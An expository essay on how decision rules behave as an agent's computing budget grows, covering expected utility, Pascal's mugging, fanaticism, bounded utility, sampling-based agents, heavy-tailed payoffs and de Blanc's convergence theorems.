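# Decision rules that change as an agent's computing budget grows

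## What a computing budget does to a decision rule

A decision rule is a method for choosing among options whose results are uncertain. The best-known one in philosophy and economics, maximising expected utility, requires the agent to weigh every possible result of every option. No person or computer can do that outside toy problems. Real agents look at some of the possibilities, make an estimate and choose. An agent's computing budget, written n, is the number of outcomes it can simulate, or search steps it can take, before choosing. Two agents with the same beliefs and wants may choose differently because one has a larger budget.

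In ordinary problems, a larger computing budget mostly makes an agent's mistakes rarer. The hard cases involve a very improbable outcome with enormous stakes. An agent with a small budget will usually miss such an outcome, but one with a larger budget may find it, and the outcome can then outweigh everything else the agent has considered.

### The standard and the procedure

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces expected utility with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walker considers two hypotheses, that it will rain (probability 0.6) and that it will stay dry (0.4). Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 in either case, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't.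 An option's expected utility is the sum of each result's probability times its utility, which is 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If 5, 0 and 10 are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of results stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

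Suppose the walker cannot do the sum and instead imagines n days, each rainy with the probability the walker assigns to rain. The walker averages the utility of going without an umbrella over those days and compares the average with 5. With one imagined day, the walker leaves the umbrella at home whenever that day is dry, which happens 40 percent of the time. With three days, the walker leaves it at home 35 percent of the time, and with 101 days, about 2 percent.

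People often confuse the standard for a decision, which is the highest expected utility, with the procedure, which is to simulate n outcomes, average them, and pick the option with the best estimate. A walker who leaves the umbrella at n = 1 and takes it at n = 101 has kept the same standard. The psychologists Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, compare the standard with the procedure and describe the standard as "intractable". Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make the same distinction using the terms of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a mind has to solve, with its ideal solution, from the algorithm the mind actually runs.

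The limit choice is the option a procedure settles on as its budget grows without bound, if it settles on one. For the walker, it is taking the umbrella, which the standard also requires. This agreement must be proved in each case, because a procedure might settle on a different option or keep switching between options forever, and in some problems the standard gives no answer.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian distinguish perfect rationality, which means acting at every instant to maximise expected utility, from calculative rationality, which means eventually returning the choice that would have been right at the start. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose bounded optimality as a better target, which means running the best program for the machine one has. On that view,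 a bigger machine may need a different program, so a growing budget can change an agent's decision procedure as well as its choices.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), is the best-known version of the worry about improbable outcomes with vast stakes. In it, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes.

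Most people would keep their five dollars. Yudkowsky's difficulty was that a respectable theory of probability, Solomonoff induction, seems to favour paying. This idealised method treats hypotheses as computer programs and halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. Simpler hypotheses are therefore more probable, as Occam's razor suggests. But a very short program can compute a very large number, so a few extra bits can increase the number of victims by a far larger factor than they reduce the probability. Yudkowsky grants that the magic powers are a complicated hypothesis with a tiny probability. But even if that probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a book as long as the Bible, multiplying it by the number of victims would still give, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

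Paying could also cause the deaths, but that possibility cancels the possibility that paying prevents them only if the two are exactly equally likely. Any difference between their probabilities, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, determines the decision.

Yudkowsky was concerned about machines. A person laughs the stranger off, but an AI running what he called "some bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction" would not do so unless it was programmed to. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, that might override everything else in its calculations, including the fate of the Earth. No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, so any real version has a limited computing budget, and Yudkowsky does not discuss how large that budget must be before the machine takes the stranger's story into account. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility that an agent relying on a limited number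 of samples would almost never be mugged.

He offered no solution. He considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory, but called this a hack because the same penalty would favour the view that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. According to the discussion site LessWrong, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty. Only one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 could be in a position to decide the fate of that many others, so the probability of being that person should shrink by about the same factor as the stakes grow.

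In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue with numbers small enough to check. The victim, Pascal, thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day, or 1 util, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange. The promise is worth 100 utils in expectation and the money only 1, so Pascal hands over the money. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has agreed that two days of happy life are twice as good as one, that 2,000 are twice as good as 1,000, and that his utility function has no bound, which the mugger's argument requires.

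### Fanaticism, and utility with or without a ceiling

Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite V large enough that getting V with probability ε and nothing otherwise is better than getting v for certain. The probability and the sure prize are fixed first, and a large enough V must exist whatever they are. Giving up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million falls well short of fanaticism in this sense, because it means accepting only one such gamble.

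Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use "recklessness" for nearly the same property as fanaticism. They show that an agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper limit. If a long shot has probability p, it has a higher expected value than the sure thing when its payoff is worth more than 1/p times as much, and without an upper limit such a payoff always exists. Philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake.

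A utility function is bounded if no outcome's utility can exceed some fixed ceiling. It can still keep rising forever, as long as the increases shrink fast enough. Wilkinson also separates value from utility: the value of happy lives might add up without limit while the utility that guides choice under risk levels off.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers 50,000 trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. If utility equals years, every trade raises expected utility almost tenfold, so the person accepts them all and ends with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. If the person instead has a bounded utility function, such as x/(x + 100) for x years, which approaches 1 as x grows, they accept the first five trades, reaching 100,000 years. They refuse the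 sixth because the 900,000 further years add less utility than the extra 0.1 percent of risk takes away.

A ceiling on utility does not by itself rule out paying muggers. Pascal would still pay if his utility rose linearly to a ceiling of 1,000 quadrillion utils. With a ceiling of a million utils, the mugger's promise would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a util to him, and he would keep his wallet.

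### How a choice can respond to a growing budget

Suppose Pascal works through the hypotheses one at a time, from most to least probable, and adds up the results so far after each step. He keeps his wallet at every budget too small to reach the honest magician hypothesis, and pays at the first budget that includes it. If no later hypothesis has comparable stakes, he pays at every larger budget too. This single switch is the simplest pattern, and the budget at which it happens depends on the honest magician hypothesis's position in the list.

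A valuation can also rise without limit as the budget grows. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the game to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. In the modern version, the prize is 2ⁿ utils if the game takes n flips. Each possible length adds (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so an agent that considers one more length at each step values the game at n utils after n steps, and this value never settles. The agent's choice can still settle. If it is offered 20 utils for certain instead, it prefers the sure 20 through step 19, is indifferent at step 20, and prefers the game from step 21 onward. Capping the value of the prizes stops the growth, as Gabriel Cramér saw in 1728. If no prize can be worth more than 2²⁰ utils, about a million, the whole game is worth 21. Other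 approaches keep the prizes unbounded and change the arithmetic. For instance, *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns the game an infinite value that still scales with probability, so a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain.

Some choices reverse more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on rivals to expected utility, describes the Pasadena game, which uses the same coin but alternates gains and losses. If heads first comes on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The probability-weighted payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Suppose an agent treats the payoffs as utilities, adds these terms in order, and can take a sure 0.7 utils instead of playing. The game looks better than the sure option after one step (1 against 0.7), worse after two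 (0.5) and better again after three (0.83). The choice flips at every step up to the 72nd, and from then on the agent declines the game, because the running total converges to about 0.693. Even this final choice depends on the order of addition, since the same terms can be rearranged to reach any total. The game therefore has no expected utility, so the standard can't be applied to it.

A mathematical result suggests that such trouble may be widespread among idealised agents. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent with a computable, unbounded utility function. The agent gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, with a computable lower bound on each probability. De Blanc constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities, infinitely often, outgrow any function a computer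 program could calculate, and so outgrow the rate at which the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum then have size 1 or more, so the sum cannot converge. However many hypotheses the agent has counted, a later one will change the total by at least one util. For computable utility functions, expected utility converges exactly when the function is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the argument to agents that act over time and whose utility depends only on what they perceive, and suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest remedy. Neither theorem shows that a comparison between two options must keep reversing, since each option's total can fail to converge while the difference between the totals stays steady. According to LessWrong, de Blanc also did not prove that every agent with unbounded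 utility is inconsistent.

The standard for such agents is still being worked out. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's probabilities, to a wider class of utility functions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the first part of its future. One can interpret the missing part as a chance of death or as total ignorance, and the two interpretations lead to different ways of calculating expected utility.

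Finally, a choice may never change. The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands. An agent that compares the two on the same simulated flips picks Altadena at every budget from n = 1 up, even though neither game has an expected utility.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theorems are the only way to learn about the limit, because nobody can run an agent with an unlimited computing budget. They hold wherever their assumptions do, but changing an assumption can remove the result. De Blanc's result, for example, no longer holds once utility has a ceiling. Many of the theorems also don't show how large the budget must be before the limiting behaviour sets in, which was the problem with the chess program.

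An optimality analysis takes a small budget as given and derives the best way to use it. *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* concludes that an agent deciding from a finite number of simulated outcomes should over-sample those with extreme utility. A small budget therefore need not lead an agent to ignore rare catastrophes. Pascal switched late because he started with the most probable hypotheses. If he had started with those with the highest stakes, he might have paid at once. The result of such an analysis depends on its assumptions about how much computation thinking requires, and it doesn't establish whether any actual agent uses its budget that way.

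Experiments on people or programs can reveal reversals that nobody predicted, but only among the budgets tried. Someone who tested the Pasadena agent only at 1, 11 and 51 steps would find it playing every time and might wrongly conclude that its choice never changes. Experiments also can't offer some of the rewards in these decision problems, such as 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

If an agent starts paying muggers once its budget is large enough, the extra computing may have corrected an oversight, or it may have exposed a fault in the goal of maximising expected utility. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so philosophical argument bears on the standard for judging the change. Yudkowsky ran into this problem in 2007. He needed a criterion other than the one the machine was computing to call its payment a mistake, and he could not say what that criterion was.

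## The argument that finite sampling protects an agent from Pascal's mugging

In December 2014 an anonymous commenter on LessWrong suggested that Pascal's mugging can't harm an agent with limited computing power. The suggestion is one paragraph in *Open thread, Dec. 15* (2014), a page for miscellaneous comments. Two readers, DanielLC and bogus, replied. The author answered both, and the exchange ended after five comments.

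The argument is that an agent with a finite computing budget can't weigh every possible world, so it should use representative sampling. It draws a finite number of worlds at random, each with the probability it assigns to that world, and picks the action that does best on average across the draws. The world in which the mugger really has magic powers is so improbable that the sample will almost never contain it, so the agent keeps its wallet and spends its computation on likelier possibilities. As the budget n grows, the sample matches the agent's full beliefs more closely, and the averages approach the true expected utilities. The commenter concluded that an agent could have an unbounded utility function and still resist the mugging.

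The trouble is that the two promises hold at different budgets. If the averages approach the true expected utilities, and those favour paying, then an agent with a large enough budget pays. The commenter thought that even in the limit the mugging would almost never decide anything, because the sample would have to be larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the mugger's world, and this "basically never happens in reality". But in the limit it always happens. Finite sampling can only delay the mugging. (The averages also need a true value to approach, and as LessWrong's entry on *Pascal’s Mugging* notes, de Blanc proved that some agents with unbounded utilities don't have one.)

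### How long the delay lasts

If an outcome has probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The chance of drawing the outcome at least once therefore depends almost entirely on np. It is about 1 percent when np is 0.01, 10 percent when np is 0.1, 63 percent when np is 1, and 95 percent when np is 3. So the commenter had the right order of magnitude, but the risk grows gradually and is noticeable well before n reaches 1/p.

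How long finite sampling protects an agent depends on how unlikely the mugger is to keep his promise. In Bostrom's version, Pascal puts the chance at one in 10 quadrillion. With a million draws, he would have a one in 10 billion chance of sampling a world in which the mugger keeps his promise. For an even chance he would need about 7 quadrillion draws, which a machine simulating a billion worlds per second would finish in 80 days, so the protection might last a few months. In Yudkowsky's version, the probability has a Bible-length string of zeros. The number of draws needed would have about as many digits, and no physical computer could make that many, so the protection is permanent for all practical purposes.

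### A good gamble and a bad one

An example with smaller numbers shows what happens as the budget passes through the critical range. Suppose a gamble costs 1 util and pays 10⁹ utils with probability 10⁻⁶. The prize is worth 1,000 utils in expectation, so the gamble is good by the standard of expected utility. If the prize were 10⁵ utils instead, it would be worth only 0.1 utils in expectation, and the gamble would be bad. An agent draws n outcomes, averages the prize over them, and accepts if the average exceeds the cost. Its chances of accepting are as follows.

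| Budget n | Accepts the good gamble | Accepts the bad gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 99,999 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100,001 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | about 0.000001% |
| 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | practically never |

More computing steadily improves the agent's choice about the good gamble, which is worth a thousand times its price. An agent with 1,000 draws nearly always turns it down, and one with ten million draws nearly always takes it. With the bad gamble, more computing at first makes the agent's choice worse. The agent is almost a hundred times as likely to take the bad gamble with 99,999 draws as with 1,000, but two more draws remove most of that error.

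The reason is that an average over n draws gives each draw a weight of 1/n, while a world of probability p should have a weight of p. If a rare world turns up once, the agent therefore overweights it by a factor of 1/(np). For a one-in-a-million outcome, that factor is 1,000 with 1,000 draws and 10 with 100,000 draws. A factor of 10 raises the apparent value of the bad gamble's prize from 0.1 utils to 1 util, which equals the 1 util the agent gives up to take the gamble. A single simulated win is therefore enough to make the agent accept if it takes fewer than 100,000 draws, but with more draws it needs at least two.

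The error then declines unevenly. It climbs from 0.5 percent to about 1.8 percent as n approaches 200,000, because two wins become more likely, and falls to 0.1 percent once the agent needs three wins. This pattern repeats at each multiple of 100,000, at lower levels each time. Someone who tested the agent at 110,000 draws and again at 190,000 would correctly conclude that extra computing made it more gullible over that range.

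The agent's highest chance of wrongly accepting, across all budgets, depends only on the ratio r of the prize's expected value to the cost. When r is below 1, this peak is about 1 − e^(−r). A ratio of 0.1 gives the 9.5 percent in the table, 0.5 gives 39 percent, and 0.9 gives 59 percent. If the mugger makes a promise ten times larger and ten times less credible, r stays the same, and the agent reaches the same peak error at ten times the budget.

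A small budget protects the agent from the bad gamble, but not because the gamble is bad. At 1,000 draws the agent almost never sees either prize, so it treats both gambles identically.

### Whether a small budget is a reason

DanielLC objected that lack of computing power is the wrong basis for refusing the mugger. A small budget excuses a mistaken refusal without making it correct. If refusing is correct, there should be a reason that also applies to an agent with plenty of computing power. DanielLC asked why, in that case, the agent should use randomness at all, since it could work out what a sampler with N draws would probably do and do that.

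The author answered that sampling is far faster than exact calculation over many variables, and that it gives roughly correct answers on a small computing budget and exactly correct ones in the limit. That is a good reason to sample, but it doesn't meet the objection. It assumes the agent is trying to find the exact expected utility, which in the mugging favours paying.

DanielLC's own suggestion does better on the two gambles than might be expected. An agent that copies the most likely choice of a sampler with N = 1,000 refuses both gambles. With N = 1,000,000 it accepts the good one. It refuses the bad one at every N, because the sampler's chance of accepting it never reaches one half. At some values of N, the agent could still accept a bad gamble with a ratio r above about 0.69. When the prize is enormous, the suggestion amounts to ignoring any outcome with a probability below about 0.69/N.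 Someone has to set this cutoff by choosing N, and the agent has to keep wanting that N after it gets a faster computer.

### Many rare hypotheses at once

Cutoffs have their own problem, because the decision can depend on how risks are grouped. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, which proposes a cutoff, gave an example about diet. Suppose unhealthy food adds a one-in-a-million chance of getting each of a million different diseases. Someone who checks the diseases one at a time would ignore every risk and eat badly, but would find a high risk if they considered the chance of getting at least one disease. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* raises the same objection using time. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, so a person with a cutoff between those two figures would worry about the risk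 over a century but ignore it in each minute.

Sampling handles the diet case well. An agent that imagines ten whole lives of unhealthy eating will find at least one of the diseases in about six of them, assuming the diseases strike independently, and it never has to decide how to classify the diseases. This is an advantage over a cutoff, but it depends on each draw covering the whole life. An agent that decides every minute whether to take a precaution, and simulates only the coming minute, again has to find an event that occurs once in 5.2 billion draws.

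Finite sampling gives weaker protection against muggers when there are many far-fetched worlds with vast stakes, because their small probabilities add up. An agent that draws n samples misses one particular world of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It misses all of these worlds with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is their combined probability and may be much larger than p.

Suppose there are a million such hypotheses, each with probability one in a billion. In half of them paying the mugger produces 10¹² utils, and in the other half refusing does. The two halves cancel, so the agent should refuse, because paying loses 1 util. With 10 draws it pays only 0.5 percent of the time. With 1,000 draws it has a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one of the hypotheses, and it follows whichever side turns up more often, so it pays 27 percent of the time. With a million draws it draws about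 a thousand of them, the two sides almost never tie, and it pays 49 percent of the time. Its error rate begins to fall only at around 10²¹ draws, when the average is precise enough for a loss of 1 util to affect the choice.

This case does the most damage to the 2014 argument, because a few hundred draws are enough to make the agent vulnerable, even if each hypothesis is unlikely.

### A mugger who names the hypothesis

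The user called bogus made a different objection, that sampling is a way of estimating a sum and importance sampling wouldn't ignore the mugging. Importance sampling draws some outcomes more often than the agent believes they occur, then corrects for this with weights. The author replied that an agent using either kind of sampling would almost never give in, but this is wrong for importance sampling. Suppose the agent draws the good gamble's winning outcome half the time and gives each win a weight of two in a million to compensate. Ten draws will include a win 99.9 percent of the time, and the agent will then accept. With the same ten draws, it will always refuse the bad gamble, because its estimate of the prize's worth can't exceed 0.2 utils.

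To pursue an improbable prize, an agent has to know about it, and the mugger describes it to the agent. In Bostrom's version, Pascal never searches for the possibility that the mugger is an honest magician. Once he has heard the offer, he can decide to pay after one multiplication, of the prize by its probability.

A sampling agent can stay protected if it treats the mugger's speech only as evidence about what sort of person says such things. It updates its beliefs, draws its thousand worlds from them, and finds that the mugger is a joker or a con artist in every one. But the agent must also avoid multiplying the stakes the mugger describes by their probability, even though it has enough computing power to do so.

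A better reason is that a hypothesis supplied by an interested party isn't a fair sample of the hypotheses. The Pasadena game shows how much this can matter. Its terms, added in order, approach 0.693. Someone who wants to sell the game could point out only the winning terms, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7, which add up to about 1.68. A buyer who stopped after the first term would estimate 1, which is closer to 0.693 and uses a quarter as many terms. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky wondered whether he had an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments that "anyone could make". Representative sampling provides some of this resistance, because a mugger can influence what the agent believes but can't pick which worlds it draws.

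This defence works when the hypotheses the mugger left out roughly balance the one he mentioned. If they don't, even a slight imbalance matters when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, and the agent's fair sample is too small to show which side it favours.

### Many decisions

Sotala's case for ignoring small probabilities relies on the length of a human life rather than on computing power. On this view, following expected utility makes sense for one-off choices because a person makes many of them and the results average out. Sotala imagines someone who accepts a mugger's deal every second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion deals, each with a probability of 10⁻²¹ of paying off. The chance that any of them pays off is about two in a trillion. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability if the person should expect the event less than once in a lifetime of such deals, but admits that this threshold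 is probably too high because it would also rule out wearing seat belts.

A sampling agent that makes many decisions also has many chances to draw the mugger's world. If it takes n fresh draws for each of D decisions, its chance of never drawing that world falls to (1 − p)ⁿᴰ. An agent that takes a million draws for each of Sotala's 1.9 billion deals has about a two-in-a-million chance of ever giving in. At the odds in Bostrom's dialogue, the chance rises to 17 percent. An agent that considers the good gamble with only 1,000 draws has a 63 percent chance of accepting it at least once in 1,000 offers, so a mugger could succeed by repeating the offer.

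The mugger could also raise his price. When the agent with 1,000 draws happens to see the good gamble's prize, it values the gamble at a million utils, a thousand times too much. A mugger who could read that estimate and charge slightly less would get nothing 99.9 percent of the time and almost a million utils the rest of the time. He would average nearly 1,000 utils per offer, the same as he could charge an agent that calculated the expected utility exactly. Representative sampling gives the right estimate on average at every budget, so it makes large payments rare without lowering the average payment. The agent loses less only if it doesn't have a million utils to hand over.

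Repetition hurts the agent more when the rare outcome is a loss. The commenter who told the diet story under Sotala's post also proposed an Inverse Lottery, in which 10,000 people take tickets and each receives $1, except for one person, chosen at random, who must pay $20,000. A ticket loses about $1 on average. An agent with 1,000 draws accepts a ticket 90 percent of the time, because its sample doesn't include the loss. With 10,000 draws it accepts 37 percent of the time, and with 100,000 draws about 3 percent. If the agent with 1,000 draws is offered a ticket in each of 10,000 such lotteries, it will accept about 9,050 of them and lose roughly $9,050 on average. The small sample that makes the agent ignore the mugger also makes it ignore risks such as house fires and car crashes.

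## Theorems on sample averages when rare outcomes carry most of the value

The good gamble and the bad gamble each have one prize of fixed size, so an agent with enough draws eventually values both correctly. When prizes come in many sizes and the largest account for most of the value, the agent's sample averages may converge very slowly or not at all.

### The law of large numbers and Hoeffding's bound

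Sampling works because of the law of large numbers. If independent draws come from a single distribution with a finite mean, their average approaches that mean with probability 1 as the number of draws grows. A finite mean requires the outcomes' absolute values to have a finite probability-weighted total. If two options have different finite means, an agent that keeps sampling both will eventually favour the better one and never switch back. The law doesn't specify how many draws this takes.

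If utilities lie within a known range of width R, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 shows that the chance of an average of n draws missing the mean by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²/R²). An agent that wants an error below t, with a failure chance of at most δ, can therefore stop at (R²/2t²) × ln(2/δ) draws. For utilities between 0 and 1, an error below 0.01 and a failure chance of 5 percent, that is about 18,400 draws. Halving the permitted error or doubling the range quadruples the number of draws, and reducing the failure chance from 5 percent to one in a million nearly quadruples it.

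Hoeffding's bound is valid but often loose. For the walker with the umbrella, the bound on the chance of a wrong choice after 101 imagined days is 13 percent, while the true chance is about 2 percent. The gap is much larger for rare prizes. For the good gamble, with its one-in-a-million chance of 10⁹ utils, the bound requires 1.5 trillion draws to bring the chance of a wrong refusal below 5 percent, although three million are enough. The bound uses only the range of outcomes, so it must hold even for the worst distribution within that range.

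An agent that also knows the variance σ² can do better. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most σ/√(nδ). For the good gamble, this bound requires 20 million draws. Neither bound helps an agent whose utilities are unbounded and have no finite variance.

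### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, the prize is 2^k utils with probability 2^(−k), so the mean is infinite. The usual law of large numbers then provides no fair price, as *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (2013) notes. William Feller found a substitute, which Berkes (2016) sets out in *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox*. After n plays, the ratio of total winnings to n log₂ n is close to 1 with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The average prize is therefore roughly log₂ n.

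The logarithm comes from the prizes that n plays are likely to include. A prize of 2^k turns up about n/2^k times, so the player typically sees only prizes up to about n utils. Each size of prize contributes about 1 util to the average, and about log₂ n sizes turn up. An agent willing to offer its simulated average to play would offer around 10 utils after a thousand simulated plays and around 20 after a million, or about 1 util more for every doubling of its budget. An agent that adds up the possible lengths of the game in order reaches 20 utils in 20 steps, but a sampling agent needs about a million plays because it has to wait for long games to turn up by chance.

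The price is also noisy, and a larger budget doesn't reduce the noise. Berkes reports Anders Martin-Löf's result that, for budgets of n = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the difference between the average and log₂ n approaches a fixed distribution. The error shrinks only relative to the price, which keeps growing. With 1,024 plays, there is a 6 percent chance that at least one prize is 32,768 utils or more, which alone would add at least 32 utils to the average. With a million plays, the chance that a single prize adds that much is still 6 percent.

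Feller's law also concerns one large budget at a time. An agent that keeps adding plays to the same sample will see occasional surges in its average. The chance that the nth play pays more than n log₂ n utils, enough to roughly double the average, lies between 1/(n log₂ n) and 2/(n log₂ n). These chances add up to infinity, so the surges never stop, but they are rare. The expected number from the thousandth play to the millionth is between a half and one. *Strong laws of large numbers for intermediately trimmed sums* (2016) gives the general result that no rescaling makes such running averages settle with probability 1 if the mean is infinite. Leaving out a few of the largest draws sometimes makes them settle.

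The agent's choice still stops changing at some point. If the alternative is a fixed sum, the average eventually rises above it and stays above it, so the agent plays.

### Power-law tails

In a power-law distribution, the chance of a value above x is x^(−a) for every x from 1 upwards, and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The mean is a/(a − 1) when a is above 1 (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026) and infinite when a is 1 or below. The St. Petersburg game is on the border between these two cases. Its chance of a prize above x is between 1/x and 2/x, so a is effectively 1.

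When a is below 1, the average grows as n^(1/a − 1). The largest of n draws is typically around n^(1/a), because about one draw in n exceeds that value, and it makes up a substantial share of the total. Dividing the total by n gives the growth rate of the average. Berkes describes Paul Lévy's 1935 proof that the total divided by n^(1/a) approaches a fixed distribution. The average is therefore n^(1/a − 1) multiplied by a random factor whose randomness does not shrink as the budget grows.

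| Exponent a | Mean | Effect of doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | the average roughly doubles |
| 0.9 | infinite | the average grows by about 8% |
| 1.1 | 11 | the typical error shrinks by about 6% |
| 1.5 | 3 | the typical error shrinks by about 21% |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | the typical error shrinks by about 29% |

When payoffs have an infinite mean, more computing can make an agent's choice worse. Suppose option A's payoffs follow a power law with a = 0.5, and option B's follow the same distribution with 1 util added, so B is clearly better. An agent that simulates each option once, separately, picks B 59 percent of the time. With n separate simulations of each option, the random difference between the two averages grows in proportion to n while B's advantage stays at 1 util, so the agent's chance of picking B falls towards 50 percent as its budget grows. If the agent used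 the same random draws for both options, it would pick B every time. The same method made the Altadena game an easy choice over the Pasadena game.

When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, so the law of large numbers applies, but the variance is infinite. The error shrinks as n^(1/a − 1), so halving it takes eight times the budget when a = 1.5 and 2,048 times when a = 1.1.

Sample averages are also more likely to be too low than too high, because the mean depends heavily on large values that small samples usually miss. With a = 1.1 the mean is 11, but 93 percent of single draws fall below it. A typical average is about 6 after a thousand draws, a little over 8 after a million and about 9.5 after a billion. An agent choosing between this option and a certain 7 utils will therefore usually take the 7 utils with a budget of a thousand draws and the uncertain option with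 a budget of a million. If the payoffs are losses, the same shortfall makes the agent too optimistic, and extra draws lead it to reject an option it would have accepted with fewer.

Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that when tails are heavy, people usually have far too little data for a sample average to tell them much about the mean. By his figure, 92 percent of observations from the kind of power law called "80/20" fall below the true mean.

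Taleb's remedy is to estimate the exponent and calculate the mean from it. For a power law that starts at 1 and has exponent a, the natural logarithms of the draws have a mean of 1/a, and the logarithms of extreme values are not extreme. With a thousand draws and a true exponent of 1.1, this method gives a mean between about 8 and 16 roughly two-thirds of the time. These estimates are imprecise but centred near the true mean of 11, while the plain average is centred near 6. The improvement comes from assuming that unseen values follow the same curve as those in the sample. An agent that applied the method to a mugger's promises would be extrapolating from ordinary experience to 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

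### Unbounded utility under algorithmic probability

De Blanc proved in 2007 that an agent's expected utilities cannot converge if it uses algorithmic probability (the family of methods that includes Solomonoff induction) and its utility function is computable and unbounded. This is worse than the case of a power law, whose tail thins out at a steady rate.

The agent must assign a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data. These probabilities may be uncomputable, as long as some program can calculate a positive lower bound for each one. The utility function may also be uncomputable, as long as its absolute value is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

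The proof uses a relative of the "busy beaver" numbers, which measure how much a short program can do before it stops. If all programs are put in a numbered list, B(x) is the largest number that any of the first x programs outputs for a certain input, leaving out programs that never finish. No computable function f can stay above B. If one did, a programmer could write a program that finds its own position m in the list, computes f(m) and outputs a larger number. B(m) would then exceed f(m), a contradiction.

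De Blanc then converts each program that finishes into a hypothesis about the world that agrees with everything the agent has observed. The hypothesis predicts that an untried action will lead to an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The conversion is computable, so the lower bounds on these hypotheses' probabilities shrink no faster than some computable rate. B outgrows every such rate infinitely often, so infinitely many terms have size 1 or more and the sum cannot converge.

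More evidence doesn't help, because the construction starts from whatever data the agent already has. In 2009 de Blanc showed that if utility depends on the agent's perceptions and is unbounded only upwards, in a way a program can verify, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If such a utility function is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

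Besides a ceiling on utility, he suggests considering fewer hypotheses or using an uncomputable utility function. For example, an agent could value a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that generates it. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting this utility function, but it has no upper limit and still gives every policy a finite expected utility.

No real computer can draw hypotheses exactly at random from such beliefs, but suppose an agent could. The average utility of its draws would have no finite value to approach. *Fluctuation theory for Markov random walks* (Alsmeyer and Buckmann, 2016) states a theorem by Harry Kesten that when independent draws have an infinite average absolute value, their running average either rises to infinity, falls to minus infinity, or swings forever between arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values.

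Applying the theorem to the difference in utility between accepting and declining on each draw shows what the agent chooses. If that difference has a finite, nonzero mean, the law of large numbers implies that the agent settles on one option as its computing budget grows, even though neither option has an expected utility. If the mean absolute difference is infinite, the agent either settles on one option or keeps switching forever.

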